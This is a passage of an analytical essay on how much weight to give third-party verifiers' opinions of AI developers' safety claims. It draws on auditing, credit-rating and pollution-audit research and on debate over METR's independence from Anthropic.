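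In a laboratory game described in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found that players with private information revealed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many of the players on the other side were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of opinions on AI evaluations get almost no feedback, since nobody tells them what a suppressed opinion contained. Some may not know that an opinion could exist, much as diners seldom saw restaurants' hygiene reports until the law made restaurants display them.

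Finally, somebody in the silent group must want to stand out. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) shows that without this condition, partial disclosure or none can be a stable outcome. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers. Even if some brands were less harmful than others, all the makers were reluctant to disclose long-term harm because the news would hurt demand for every brand. An AI developer whose model is slightly less dangerous than its rivals' may stay silent for the same reason. For such claims, announcing engagements may not be enough, and the case for a law requiring publication is stronger.

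### Three verifiers reading the same folder

If three verifiers as good as the Pell Institute each gave Dunmore AI a clean opinion, and their mistakes were independent, the water company could multiply by 4.75 three times. The chance that the claim is false would fall to about 0.2%. But suppose all three read the same folder of evidence, which Dunmore AI put together. For 15% of false claims, the folder contains nothing that could reveal the problem, so every verifier clears the claim. For the rest, each verifier independently misses the problem about 6% of the time. Each one still clears 20% of false claims overall, so a single opinion is worth what it was before. Together they are worth far less than they seem:

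| Clean opinions | Chance that the claim is false |
|---|---|
| One | 5% |
| Three, with independent mistakes | 0.2% |
| Three, reading the same folder | 4.2% |
| Ten, reading the same folder | 5.9% |
| Two, each gathering its own evidence, with independent mistakes | 1.1% |

The second and third verifiers hardly help, because they mostly protect against careless reading, which is not the main danger. Ten clean opinions are slightly weaker evidence than one. Sound verifiers wrongly modify their opinion on one true claim in 20, so ten of them would all give clean opinions on a true claim only about 60% of the time, but they would always do so if the folder were misleading.

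Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in police line-ups. They assumed a 1% chance that the police had run the line-up so badly that witnesses would pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If the odds of guilt started out even, no number of unanimous witnesses could then raise the probability of guilt to 95%. They note that under ancient Jewish law, if the judges voted unanimously to condemn a defendant to death, the court had to acquit.

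Verifiers can partly protect themselves by being suspicious of the evidence a developer gives them. In one version of Milgrom's model, the buyer has time to look at only some of the salesman's data. The salesman shows the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of these. A verifier that treats a developer's selection as a random sample will be overconfident, and adding two more verifiers who make the same mistake won't correct it. Three teams reading the incomplete first batch of transcripts that OpenAI gave METR after the Hugging Face attack would all have missed the same evidence. A second verifier is most useful when it can ask for evidence that the first one never saw.

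### When nobody knows the rates

A sceptic will object that the 95% and the 20% are made up, and that nobody knows the real figures for any AI verifier. This is true, but several conclusions hold across a wide range of figures. Each row below changes the stated assumptions and keeps the rest of the example as it was:

| What the reader sees | What changes | Chance that the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
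| Clean opinion | Verifier clears anywhere from 80% to 100% of true claims | 5.9% to 4.8% |
| Clean opinion | Verifier clears anywhere from 5% to 60% of false claims | 1.3% to 14% |
| Modified opinion | Verifier wrongly modifies anywhere from 1% to 20% of opinions on true claims | 95% to 50% |
| Silence; one developer in ten secretly hires a verifier | Verifier is anywhere from worthless to perfect | 20% to 22% |
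| Silence after an announced engagement | Verifier is poor, clearing 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones | 50% |

How much a clean opinion should change a reader's mind depends mainly on how often the verifier clears false claims, and little on how often it clears true ones. If an engagement was announced and no opinion follows, readers should treat that as a serious warning, even if the verifier is poor. When engagements are kept secret, the absence of an opinion gives readers almost no information, even if the verifier is perfect. The case for announcing engagements therefore doesn't depend on knowing how good verifiers are.

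The starting estimate matters. A reader who began at 50% would end at 17% after a clean opinion from a sound verifier, and one who began at 5% would end at about 1%. Readers with different starting estimates can therefore agree completely about the Pell Institute and still disagree about Dunmore AI.

A reader who doesn't know how often a verifier clears false claims can still estimate how much its opinion should count. *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (2016) deals with witnesses of unknown reliability by treating every level of reliability as equally likely at first. If the water company treats the institute's rate of clearing false claims this way, the average rate is 50%, and a clean opinion lowers the chance of falsehood from 20% to about 12%. Assuming 50% is sensible for a new verifier that seems competent with true claims but has no history.

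A published record would narrow the range. If a verifier has issued ten opinions, all clean, the earlier one-in-four suspicion that it clears everything should rise by an amount that depends on how many of the claims it sees are false. If a fifth are false, a sound verifier would clear all ten only 11% of the time, and the suspicion should rise to 76%. If developers bring it only true claims, a sound verifier would clear all ten much more often, and the suspicion should rise only to 36%. One modified opinion would show that the verifier doesn't clear everything.

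The rate at which a verifier misses false claims matters most, but it takes longest to learn because outsiders first have to find out which claims were false. A verifier would have to catch about 14 false claims in a row before readers could be fairly sure that it misses fewer than one in five. If a fifth of claims are false, that takes around 70 opinions, and outsiders may never learn whether some of the claims were true. Financial auditors have worked long enough for researchers to measure some of their error rates, but AI verifiers have not. The public record of AI verifiers' work is also incomplete. Brundage and colleagues found that developers' reports on their models often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little detail about methods.

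Testing verifiers with planted errors would be quicker. Dranove and Jin mention that many local motor vehicle departments test smog-check inspectors anonymously. An accrediting body could similarly give verifiers old cases with known faults, or persuade a developer to include a false claim among its true ones. Fourteen such tests would reveal as much about missed errors as 70 ordinary opinions, provided the planted faults were about as hard to find as real ones. A useful record would list every engagement with its start date, the exact claim, the opinion or the reason there wasn't one, and anything that later showed the opinion to be right or wrong.

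### Questions to ask of any opinion

1. How likely did the claim seem before the opinion came out? A clean opinion on an implausible claim may still leave it doubtful.
2. Has this verifier ever modified an opinion, and would it have modified this one if the claim were false?
3. If the claim were false, would the evidence that the verifier saw have revealed it?
4. Who chose that evidence? If the developer did, what might it have left out?
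5. Would readers have heard about an unfavourable result? If the developer could have blocked one, they should find out whether the verifier announced the work in advance.
6. Did the developer hire anyone else to check the same claim, and what happened to their opinions?
7. If several verifiers agree, did each gather its own evidence?
8. How wrong would the verifier's error rates have to be before the reader decided differently? An insurer that would charge the same premium at 5% and at 14% doesn't need to know them precisely.

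## Whether a verifier's reputation can stand in for the evidence

Until the Pell Institute has a long record, an insurer can't know how often it clears false claims. The insurer may assume that the Institute would never risk its good name for one client. Audit firms and rating agencies have defended themselves with this argument for decades, and it comes down to an inequality. A verifier that cares only about money will stay honest if:

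*gain from a false clean opinion < chance of exposure × future business lost*

Suppose a false clean opinion would bring the institute $2 million of further work from Dunmore AI, and exposure would cost it $50 million of future business. Honesty is more profitable only if the chance of exposure is above 2 ÷ 50, or 4%. A verifier can also gain without a bribe, since skipping three weeks of checking and signing anyway saves the cost of those weeks.

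Keeping the evidence secret makes a false opinion less likely to be exposed. For exposure to happen, the claim has to turn out false in a way that people notice, and then somebody has to show that the institute knew or should have known. Suppose the chance that people notice is 20%. If the transcripts are public, rival experts can recheck them, and the chance of then showing fault might be 50%, so the overall chance of exposure is 10%. If the transcripts are secret, the chance of showing fault might be only 10%, so the overall chance is 2%. This cuts the institute's expected loss from $5 million to $1 million, which makes a false opinion profitable.

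Delay has a similar effect. If exposure would take five years and the institute discounts future money at 10% a year, a $50 million loss is worth about $31 million today, so the chance of exposure has to be above 6.4%.

Many verifiers would stay honest even when honesty hurt their own interests. But a reader who trusts them for that reason is relying on their character, and fame is only indirect evidence of character.

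### What economists' models predict

In *Auditor Size and Audit Quality*, DeAngelo (1981) argued that big audit firms can be expected to be more honest than small ones. An auditor spends a lot in its first year learning how a client works, and makes its money in later years, when the work is cheaper. Each client therefore has some power over the auditor, which doesn't want to lose that later income. But its other clients might leave if they caught it covering something up, so an auditor with more clients has more to lose by cheating.

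A verifier has much more reason to protect its reputation when more business depends on it. Suppose an auditor's clients are all equally valuable, and it will lose one if it refuses to sign false accounts but all of them if it signs and is caught. An auditor with 100 clients does better by refusing if the chance of being caught is above 1%, while an auditor with four clients does better by refusing only if the chance is above 25%.

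Arthur Andersen is a counterexample. It was one of the world's five largest audit firms, and the $52 million that Enron paid it in 2000 was less than 1% of Andersen's revenue. The firm as a whole had little reason to protect Enron, but the Houston partners who handled the account had much more to lose. Readers should therefore ask what both the organisation and the people who sign its opinion stand to lose.

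A certifier that never lies may still reveal very little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a monopolist that can test a product perfectly and chooses in advance how much of the result to publish. For example, sellers' goods might be worth anything from $0 to $100, with every value equally likely. The monopolist gives the same certificate to everyone who pays, so certified goods sell for the average, $50. Buyers assume that uncertified goods are worthless, so every seller will pay almost $50 for a certificate, even though it gives buyers no information about quality.

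If the monopolist published the exact value instead, its most profitable fee would be $25, and only sellers with goods worth at least $50 would pay it. Buyers would expect uncertified goods to come from the worse half and would pay $25 for them, the average value in that half. A certificate would therefore raise the price of goods worth $50 by exactly the fee, and the price of poorer goods by less. With half the sellers paying $25, the monopolist would earn an average of $12.50 per seller, about a quarter as much as before. In Lizzeri's more general model, the monopolist reveals only whether quality meets some minimum standard.

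METR charges no fees, so this profit motive doesn't apply to it. It could apply to a commercial verifier whose standard is so low that nearly every developer passes. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. But competition can also make certification less reliable when sellers pick the certifier. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that as the agency Fitch gained market share, its two larger rivals gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting defaults.

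Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, asked whether fear for its reputation would keep a rating agency honest. Their model works roughly as follows:

1. Some agencies always tell the truth, and others do so only when it pays. Investors can't tell which kind they are dealing with.
2. An agency that avoids mistakes gradually wins investors' trust, and issuers will pay more for its ratings.
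3. An opportunistic agency can collect an extra fee by giving a bad product a good rating. If the product fails, investors discover what kind of agency it is and stop trusting it.

A credit rating agency with a poor reputation has a lot to gain from rating honestly. Once investors trust it almost completely, another honest rating adds little to its reputation, while the fee it can earn for a dishonest one is at its highest. Mathis and colleagues showed that reputation keeps an agency honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. If those ratings become its main business, it is sometimes too lenient, and once its reputation is good enough, it inflates the rating of every bad product. A long clean record is therefore less reassuring than it looks when a verifier is paid for each favourable opinion.

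A verifier's good reputation in one kind of work may also give little assurance about another. A rating agency known for judging company bonds had no record of rating the complicated mortgage products of the 2000s, so it had little reputation in that area to lose. Most AI evaluations are at least as new as those products were then.

A verifier that badly wants to look reliable may still be unreliable. A column on VoxEU argues that rating agencies' concern for their reputation is different from a concern for reliable ratings. If the Pell Institute's private evidence contradicts what every other expert believes, publishing a dissenting conclusion is risky. The institute will look foolish if it alone is wrong, but hardly anyone will blame it for a mistake that everybody else made too. Keeping the evidence confidential adds to the temptation to agree with the other experts, because the institute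 can't show readers why it disagreed.

### What happened to auditors after scandals

In January 2002 Andersen admitted that its staff had destroyed a significant number of documents about Enron. Chaney and Philipich (2002), in *Shredded Reputation*, found that over the next three days the share prices of about 280 other Andersen clients fell about 2% more than expected given the market's movement. Clients of the Houston office did worse. One would expect these falls if investors had come to trust Andersen's audits less.

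Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008) challenged that explanation in *The Market Reaction to Arthur Andersen's Role in the Enron Scandal*. Other news was also moving the share prices of Andersen's clients, many of which were in industries already in trouble, such as energy. Its Houston clients were especially exposed. After allowing for such differences, the researchers found little they could confidently attribute to Andersen's reputation.

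American evidence is also hard to interpret because investors can sue an auditor when accounts turn out to be false. An auditor that is about to collapse can't pay damages, so its clients' shares might fall even if nobody thinks less of its work. Researchers therefore looked for scandals in countries where shareholders rarely won money from auditors.

In 2002, it emerged that ComROAD, a German seller of vehicle navigation technology, had invented nearly all of its revenue. KPMG had audited the accounts. Weber, Willenborg and Zhang (2008), in *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?*, found that shares in KPMG's other German clients fell about 3% around the main events of the scandal. The loss was greater for companies whose investors had a greater need for a good audit. More clients than usual also dropped KPMG that year.

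Japan's regulator suspended the audit firm ChuoAoyama for two months in 2006, after Kanebo, a cosmetics company it had audited, committed a huge fraud. *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (Skinner and Srinivasan, 2012) found that about a quarter of the firm's clients then left, and that large companies and those with more room to grow were more likely to go. Some clients may have left only because a suspended auditor couldn't do their audits, but that would not explain why these companies, which had the most to gain from a trusted auditor, were more likely to leave.

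The German and Japanese studies are good evidence that auditors lose business when they are caught, but they don't show how often the fear of losing it keeps auditors honest. All three firms had excellent reputations before these scandals. Most of ChuoAoyama's clients stayed at first, so an auditor may have less to lose than DeAngelo's argument suggests. If an auditor loses only a quarter of its business when exposed, one with 100 equal clients needs a 4% chance of exposure to stay honest, rather than 1%. One with four equal clients would break even on cheating even if exposure were certain.

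### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to change auditors' incentives comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that required certain plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

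About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made several changes at once:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- They sent other engineers to repeat a random selection of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors kept reporting emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for one common air pollutant, while the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Plants audited under it then reduced their pollution, presumably because buying a good result was no longer cheaper than cleaning up.

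The old auditors had reputations to protect, but the plants were their customers. A heavily polluting plant wants a lenient auditor, so being known for leniency probably brought them work. An AI verifier also has one reputation with readers and another with developers, and it will be tempted to protect its reputation with developers, because that brings in business.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the main result doesn't show how much each contributed. Random assignment and central payment remove most of the gain from a false report, while repeat measurements make a false report more likely to be caught. Copying only the cheapest part may not produce the same result. Pollution is also much easier to measure again than the risk of losing control of an AI model.

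### Why reputation is weaker for AI verifiers

An AI verifier has very few potential clients. METR's Frontier Risk Report covered four developers, and losing access to any of them would badly damage METR's work. Losing one client would hurt a big audit firm much less.

False opinions on AI are also harder to discover. ComROAD's invented sales could be discovered because the money was missing, but a developer can be wrong about catastrophic risk for years without a catastrophe happening. Suppose a verifier agrees that the annual risk of a catastrophe is 0.1% when it is 5%. No catastrophe would happen in 95 years out of 100, and readers would think the verifier had been right. If a catastrophe did happen, the verifier's loss of future business might matter little by comparison. Reputation should work better for narrow claims, such as Dunmore AI's claim about its 200 runs, because a later reviewer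 can recount them.

Refusing fees removes the most obvious reward for a false opinion, but access is valuable too. A nonprofit with no access has much less to offer its donors, and its staff can't do the research they joined to do. In *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, the AI Evaluator Forum asks evaluators not to accept any payment or other reward that depends on what they find. A developer can formally comply with this condition and still invite back only the verifiers it likes.

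Donors who give because they fear AI may push a verifier in the opposite direction, since alarming findings may impress them more than reassuring ones. A reader therefore can't assume that any bias favours the developer. Donors may also value accuracy most, in which case their money makes the verifier more honest.

Accenture has far more clients to lose than METR, but those clients hire it mostly for other work, and many may not care how strict it is with AI models. It also gets paid by the company it evaluates. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic acknowledged pooled or government funding would be better.

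### The dispute over METR's independence

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that evaluators such as METR work inside AI companies, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered with a flat no. METR's published policies and record answer some of the objections better than others:

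| Gyges's objection | METR's policy or record | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| METR's staff are too close to Anthropic's | METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them | Which reviewers have which ties |
| Free tokens are worth money | METR accepts no funding from AI companies and discloses that it uses significant free tokens | How much the tokens are worth |
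| Some of METR's money traces back to investors in Anthropic | METR names many of its donors and can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies | Money from investors that arrives through other organisations |
| About 35 staff can't oversee a company of thousands | METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months | Whether it can hire enough experts without taking them from the developers |
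| Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes | METR has published unfavourable findings and still has access | What would happen after a much worse finding |

Gyges argues that METR's staff would probably have to step aside if they were accountants, because an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. METR says its policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Disclosure helps, but a general statement that some staff have friends at AI companies is of little use to readers. A statement about the few people who wrote the opinion would be more informative.

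The donor argument is more speculative. A charity now called Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, supported the organisation from which METR separated in 2023. Coefficient also funded a programme at the RAND Corporation that later gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects everyone expected the money to reach METR, but concedes there is no proof. Even if they did, a donor with shares in Anthropic would have only weak, indirect influence over METR as long as METR could replace the money, and its recent fundraising suggests that it could.

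Some White House officials and AI executives raised similar doubts that week. They thought evaluators were too close to the leading developers, Curi reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026). One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to a safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR replied that the researcher joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies point out that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at a developer are good at evaluating its models. That is a fair reason to hire them, but a weaker reason to let them review a former employer straight away.

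The rules evaluators have written for themselves don't deal well with staff who move to or from developers. AEF-1, the Forum's standard, includes a checklist question on whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that this misses people who have just left a developer or are about to join one. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about the previous four years. METR correctly recorded "No" on the checklist in its November assessment, despite one team member's job talks with Anthropic. It disclosed the talks anyway, so in this case its practice was better than the standard.

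Investment by a developer's competitors is another gap. Bak-Coleman notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which OpenAI chose in November as an embedded evaluator. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not disqualify Goodfire. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Still, an evaluator could have a financial reason to be too harsh on its investor's rival, and a sensible policy would cover that as well.

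Having other evaluators review METR's work helps less if they come from the same circle. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found the same names recurring among the Forum's 12 member organisations. For example, a METR board member had been a founding adviser to another evaluator, Transluce. People with similar backgrounds and funders may make similar mistakes, even if they are all honest.

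METR's best answer to doubts about its independence is its record. In May it found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Its staff have also found weaknesses in the internal monitoring of both Anthropic and OpenAI, and METR's *Updates* shows that it published the OpenAI findings on 22 October. A captive verifier would be unlikely to have done all this. But in its reviews of October 2025 and of March, May and November 2026, METR criticised parts of Anthropic's case and still agreed that the risk was low. It may have been right every time, but readers haven't yet seen it tell a developer that its model is too dangerous, which would be a much harder test of its independence.

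Gyges is right that METR can't be a check on Anthropic the way a bank supervisor is on a bank, because METR can't order Anthropic to do anything and Anthropic can end its access. But the public can still learn from METR's opinions if some of them are unfavorable, just as diners can learn from a restaurant critic who can't close a kitchen but sometimes writes negative reviews.

### Adding to what a verifier stands to lose

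Making verifiers liable to readers would make false opinions more expensive for them, but courts have been reluctant to impose this liability on auditors. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue an audit firm for carelessness, fearing that auditors would owe unlimited sums to strangers, though it left them liable for fraud. Britain's House of Lords also protected auditors from investors' claims in *Caparo v Dickman* (1990). American law is stricter when a company issues new shares. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue the auditor over false accounts in the registration document, and the auditor has to show that it investigated reasonably.

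Liability makes exposure more likely as well as more expensive, even when the evidence is secret, because a judge can order the verifier to hand over its full report under a confidentiality order. But no verifier could pay for a catastrophe. METR's $71 million would cover only a small part of the $1 billion in damage that is one of California's thresholds for catastrophic risk. Fear of ruin might also lead verifiers to write opinions too vague to rely on. A reasonable law would hold verifiers liable for opinions they knew were false or signed recklessly, up to a limit they could insure.

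A regulator can also fine a verifier before any reader suffers a loss. In the Pell Institute's case, with a 2% chance of exposure, the fine would have to be more than $50 million to make honesty more profitable than dishonesty. Raising the chance of exposure to 10% would achieve the same without any fine. Rechecking more of a small verifier's work is therefore better than threatening it with an enormous penalty. Regulators could also ban individuals from signing opinions, which would affect people at large firms who are little deterred by the risk to their firm's reputation.

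Random assignment would reduce what a verifier gains from giving a false opinion. Every developer would pay into a fund, and an independent body would draw a verifier at random from an approved list. Mathis and colleagues proposed a similar "platform-pays" model for rating agencies. AI has few competent verifiers, and the draw would have to take place among specialists in the relevant field, because a biologist could not usefully examine network security. A developer should be able to object to a verifier with a real conflict of interest or poor security, but not to one it merely finds too strict. Even three qualified candidates would help, because no verifier could count on getting the next job by pleasing Dunmore AI.

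Finally, somebody could keep a public score of how verifiers' opinions turned out. Each verifier would attach a probability to each claim, and its penalty would be the square of the difference between that probability and the result (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). Forecasters call this a Brier score. A verifier that gives 95% to a claim that turns out false would get a penalty of about 0.90, compared with 0.36 if it had said 60%.

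This method rewards a verifier for reporting its actual confidence. Suppose the Pell Institute privately thinks there is an 80% chance that a claim is true. Its expected penalty is 0.16 if it publishes 80% and about 0.18 if it exaggerates to 95%. The score would work for claims that somebody can later settle, such as whether the developer had left runs out of its count or how well its next model would perform. It would be of little use for claims about catastrophic risk, which may never be settled. A verifier could also improve its score by accepting only easy claims, so the scorekeeper should compare verifiers on claims of similar difficulty and publish how many of each verifier's opinions remain unsettled.

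## How investors and regulators reacted to modified audit opinions

AI verifiers have published too few opinions to evaluate, but auditors have issued unfavourable reports on companies for decades. Researchers have used those reports to test whether investors change their minds in response and to measure how often the auditors turn out to be right.

Most of the American evidence concerns two kinds of report. Until the late 1980s, auditors could approve accounts "subject to" some uncertainty, such as the outcome of a lawsuit. They also issue going-concern warnings when they have substantial doubt that a company can stay in business for the next year. Today a going-concern warning usually accompanies a clean opinion, because a failing company's accounts can be accurate. Researchers still tend to count a report with such a warning as a modified opinion.

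### How an event study isolates one announcement

As with auditor resignations, researchers use event studies to estimate how far an announcement moved a share price:

1. They find the day on which investors first learned the news.
2. They use earlier months to work out how the share normally moves with the market.
3. They subtract the expected movement from the actual one to get the abnormal return. If a share that usually tracks the market falls 5% on a day when the market falls 1%, its abnormal return is -4%.
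4. They average the abnormal returns of many companies, so that unrelated news about each company roughly cancels out.

The last step, averaging across companies, works badly for audit opinions because the other news is related to the opinion. A company in trouble often publishes its auditor's warning and its bad results on the same day, so an average over hundreds of such companies still combines the effects of both. It can also be unclear which date to study. El Badlaoui, Cherqaoui and Er-Rami (2023), in *Market reaction to modified audit opinions*, list several dates that researchers have tried, including the day the auditor signed, the earnings announcement, the filing of the annual report and the first newspaper story.

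Investors may also have expected the opinion. Suppose a share is worth $100 without a warning from the auditor and $90 with one. If investors think a warning is 80% likely, the price will already be down to $92, and the warning will lower it by only about 2%. If they think it is 10% likely, the price will fall from $99 to $90, or about 9%. An event study therefore measures how much an opinion surprised investors, which can be very different from how much it mattered.

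### Early studies of qualified opinions

Elliott (1982) and Dodd and colleagues (1984) found no systematic price response to American audit qualifications, according to the survey of earlier research in Chen, Hu and colleagues' working paper *When auditors say “no”, does the market listen?* In Australia, Shevlin and Whittred (1984) also found no substantial evidence of an effect in the month of the announcement, after allowing for whether profits were better or worse than expected. But companies with some types of qualification had already done unusually badly over the previous twelve months, so investors probably knew about the trouble before the auditor reported it.

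Other researchers looked for opinions that were more likely to be news to investors. In 1986 Dopuch and colleagues found that share prices fell when the *Wall Street Journal* reported a "subject to" opinion. Letourneau, in *Evidence on whether media disclosure of "subject to" audit opinions affects stock prices*, repeated the test with newer data and found no reaction after removing contaminated observations. Loudder and colleagues (1992) accounted for expectations and found a negative reaction to qualifications, but Chen, Hu and colleagues describe it as economically very weak.

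In the cleanest test, *The information content of withdrawn audit qualifications* (Fields and Wilkins, 1991) examined 52 cases from 1978 to 1987 in which an auditor withdrew a qualification and the company announced nothing else that might have moved its shares. The sample is small, but returns rose, which is hard to explain unless investors had cared about the qualification.

### Going-concern warnings and the bad results that come with them

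*Investor Reaction to Going Concern Audit Reports* (Menon and Williams, 2010) found, in a much larger sample than earlier researchers had used, that share prices fell when companies disclosed going-concern warnings. Prices fell further when the auditor mentioned trouble obtaining finance. Such a warning might itself do damage, since a lender who reads it may refuse the loan that would have saved the company.

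Myers, Shipman and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the market response to going concern modifications*, argued that most of the apparent reaction to going concern warnings was a reaction to other news. Companies usually disclose a new warning together with their earnings, so they compared companies that did this with others that announced their earnings first and disclosed the warning later. Because both groups received warnings, the comparison separates the effect of the warning from that of being in trouble. Share prices fell sharply around the earnings announcements, but the extra fall due to the warning was statistically weak and much smaller than earlier research had suggested.

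One reason is that American rules require managers to describe the company's financial difficulties themselves, so the auditor's warning repeats what investors can read a few pages earlier. But managers who know the auditor is about to issue a warning have little to gain from hiding the problem, and an event study cannot show how frank they would have been without an auditor. The same researchers noticed that a change in when a company reports earnings can signal a coming warning. Among newly warned companies that changed their reporting schedule, 86% had announced earnings early the year before but now waited for the audit report.

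Geiger and Kumas found in *Anticipation and Reaction to Going Concern Modified Audit Opinions by Sophisticated Investors* that American institutional investors sold more of a company's shares than they bought in the months before its first going-concern warning.

Small investors may react more slowly. Kausar, Taffler and Tan (2009), in *The Going-Concern Market Anomaly*, found that share prices drifted down by 14% in the year after a first going-concern warning, although the market responded fully when an auditor later withdrew one. They think investors are reluctant to accept bad news. Another explanation is that trading failing companies' shares is expensive, so even investors who expect a further fall cannot profit from it. The drift is disputed, because Ogneva and Subramanyam (2007) found none in Australia, and their American result depended on how they calculated the expected return.

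If an auditor's warning is informative, a later bankruptcy should surprise investors less. Chen and Church (1996) found this for "subject to" warnings. Holder-Webb and Wilkins, in *The Incremental Information Content of SAS No. 59 Going-Concern Opinions*, extended the test to the more explicit warnings that American auditors began issuing after 1988, and found that shares in warned companies fell less when the companies filed for bankruptcy. This approach avoids the problem of earnings news arriving at the same time as the warning, but the company's visible decline may also have prepared investors for the bankruptcy.

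### What happened in China

China is a useful comparison because its regulator lets companies publish accounts that the auditor has qualified for breaking accounting rules. Chen, Su and Zhao (2000), in *An Emerging Market's Reaction to Initial Modified Audit Opinions*, studied the Shanghai exchange soon after modified opinions became common there. They found that share prices fell in response, even after accounting for other announcements, but that investors did not agree a modified opinion was bad news until the second year.

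Investors also reacted in much the same way to a qualified opinion and to a clean opinion with explanatory notes. In China, auditors often used the notes as a milder substitute for a qualification, so investors may have been right to ignore the difference. Their reaction still suggests that verifiers cannot expect readers to distinguish between two grades that verifiers themselves use interchangeably.

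Chen, Hu and colleagues revisited the subject using 20,434 annual reports from 1995 to 2011, about one in eleven of which had a modified opinion. They chose China partly because investors there seemed especially likely to overlook an auditor's opinion. Individuals accounted for 82% of trading in Shanghai as late as 2013, and limits on short selling made it hard to bet against a bad company.

Companies that received modified opinions did worse the following year, and those already doing badly recovered more slowly than companies with similar results and clean opinions. Of 48 companies delisted for poor performance, 47 had received a modified opinion in their final year. The researchers add in the published version of their paper (2020) that companies with modified opinions were more likely to misreport. Share prices fell when the opinions came out and did not keep falling over the next twelve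 months, so these supposedly unsophisticated investors seem to have judged the news about right.

Czernkowski, Green and Wang (2010), in *The value of audit qualifications in China*, reached the opposite conclusion from a smaller sample. The samples and periods in this table come partly from the review by El Badlaoui and colleagues:

| Study | Opinions studied | Period measured | What happened to share prices |
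|---|---|---|---|
| Fields and Wilkins | 52 withdrawn qualifications, US, 1978–1987 | Around the announcement | Rose |
| Menon and Williams | 1,194 going-concern warnings, US, 1995–2006 | Five days before to five days after | Fell |
| Myers and colleagues | 852 new going-concern warnings, US, 2002–2013 | Day of the news and the next two days | Fell sharply, but mostly because of other news |
| Kausar and colleagues | First going-concern warnings, US, 1993–2005 | The following year | Drifted down 14% |
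| Czernkowski and colleagues | 386 modified opinions, China, 1999–2003 | One day before to one day after | No significant change |
| Chen, Hu and colleagues | About 1,900 modified opinions, China, 1995–2011 | Three days, then the following year | Fell at once, with no later drift |

El Badlaoui and colleagues counted results across 44 event studies published between 2010 and 2020. Of the 22 studies on developed countries, 21 found a significant reaction, compared with six of the 22 on developing countries. Five of those six concerned China. The reviewers think less efficient markets and weaker research methods may explain the difference.

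The count overstates how clear the evidence is. It includes Myers and colleagues among the studies that found a reaction, although they mainly concluded that the warning itself added little. One of the five Chinese studies is about outside directors who voted against management, so it hardly concerns auditors. Many of the negative results come from tiny samples, such as six opinions in Brazil and 16 in Greece. If returns vary as much as in the earlier example about resignations, an average over 16 companies is uncertain by about five percentage points either way, which could easily hide a real fall of 3%.

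### How often going-concern warnings are right

Bankruptcy gives researchers something that a share price can't, a definite outcome to compare with the auditor's judgment. Chen, Hu and colleagues cite figures from Carson and colleagues (2013) for American companies between 2000 and 2010. About 0.45% filed for bankruptcy. Auditors had warned about 60.1% of them in the year before and missed the other 39.9%. They had also warned about 15.7% of the companies that did not go bankrupt. For 100,000 companies, those rates give:

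| | Went bankrupt | Did not | Share that went bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 269 | 15,630 | 1.7% |
| No warning | 179 | 83,922 | 0.2% |

A warned company was about eight times as likely to go bankrupt as an unwarned one. More than 98% of warned companies still avoided bankruptcy, because only 0.45% of all companies went bankrupt. Warnings went to 60.1% of the companies that went bankrupt and 15.7% of those that didn't, a likelihood ratio of about 3.8. A warning with that ratio would raise a starting risk of 20% to about 49%, but it raises a starting risk of 0.45% to only about 1.7%.

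Some of the "false alarms" were probably justified. An auditor has to report substantial doubt, which is a lower standard than predicting bankruptcy, and a company can collapse without filing for bankruptcy. A warning can also look mistaken because it frightened managers or shareholders into rescuing the company. In other cases, a warning can contribute to a company's failure by driving away lenders.

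Myers and colleagues report that about 9% of newly warned companies failed, compared with 0.5% of unwarned companies with similar profits, debts and signs of distress. The 9% rate is higher than Carson's figures, perhaps partly because Myers and colleagues counted only new warnings, while a small company can carry the same warning for years. The gap between 9% and 0.5% shows that auditors were responding to problems that the usual financial ratios miss, such as a broken loan agreement or a supplier in difficulty. Myers and colleagues did not treat the gap as the effect of a warning.

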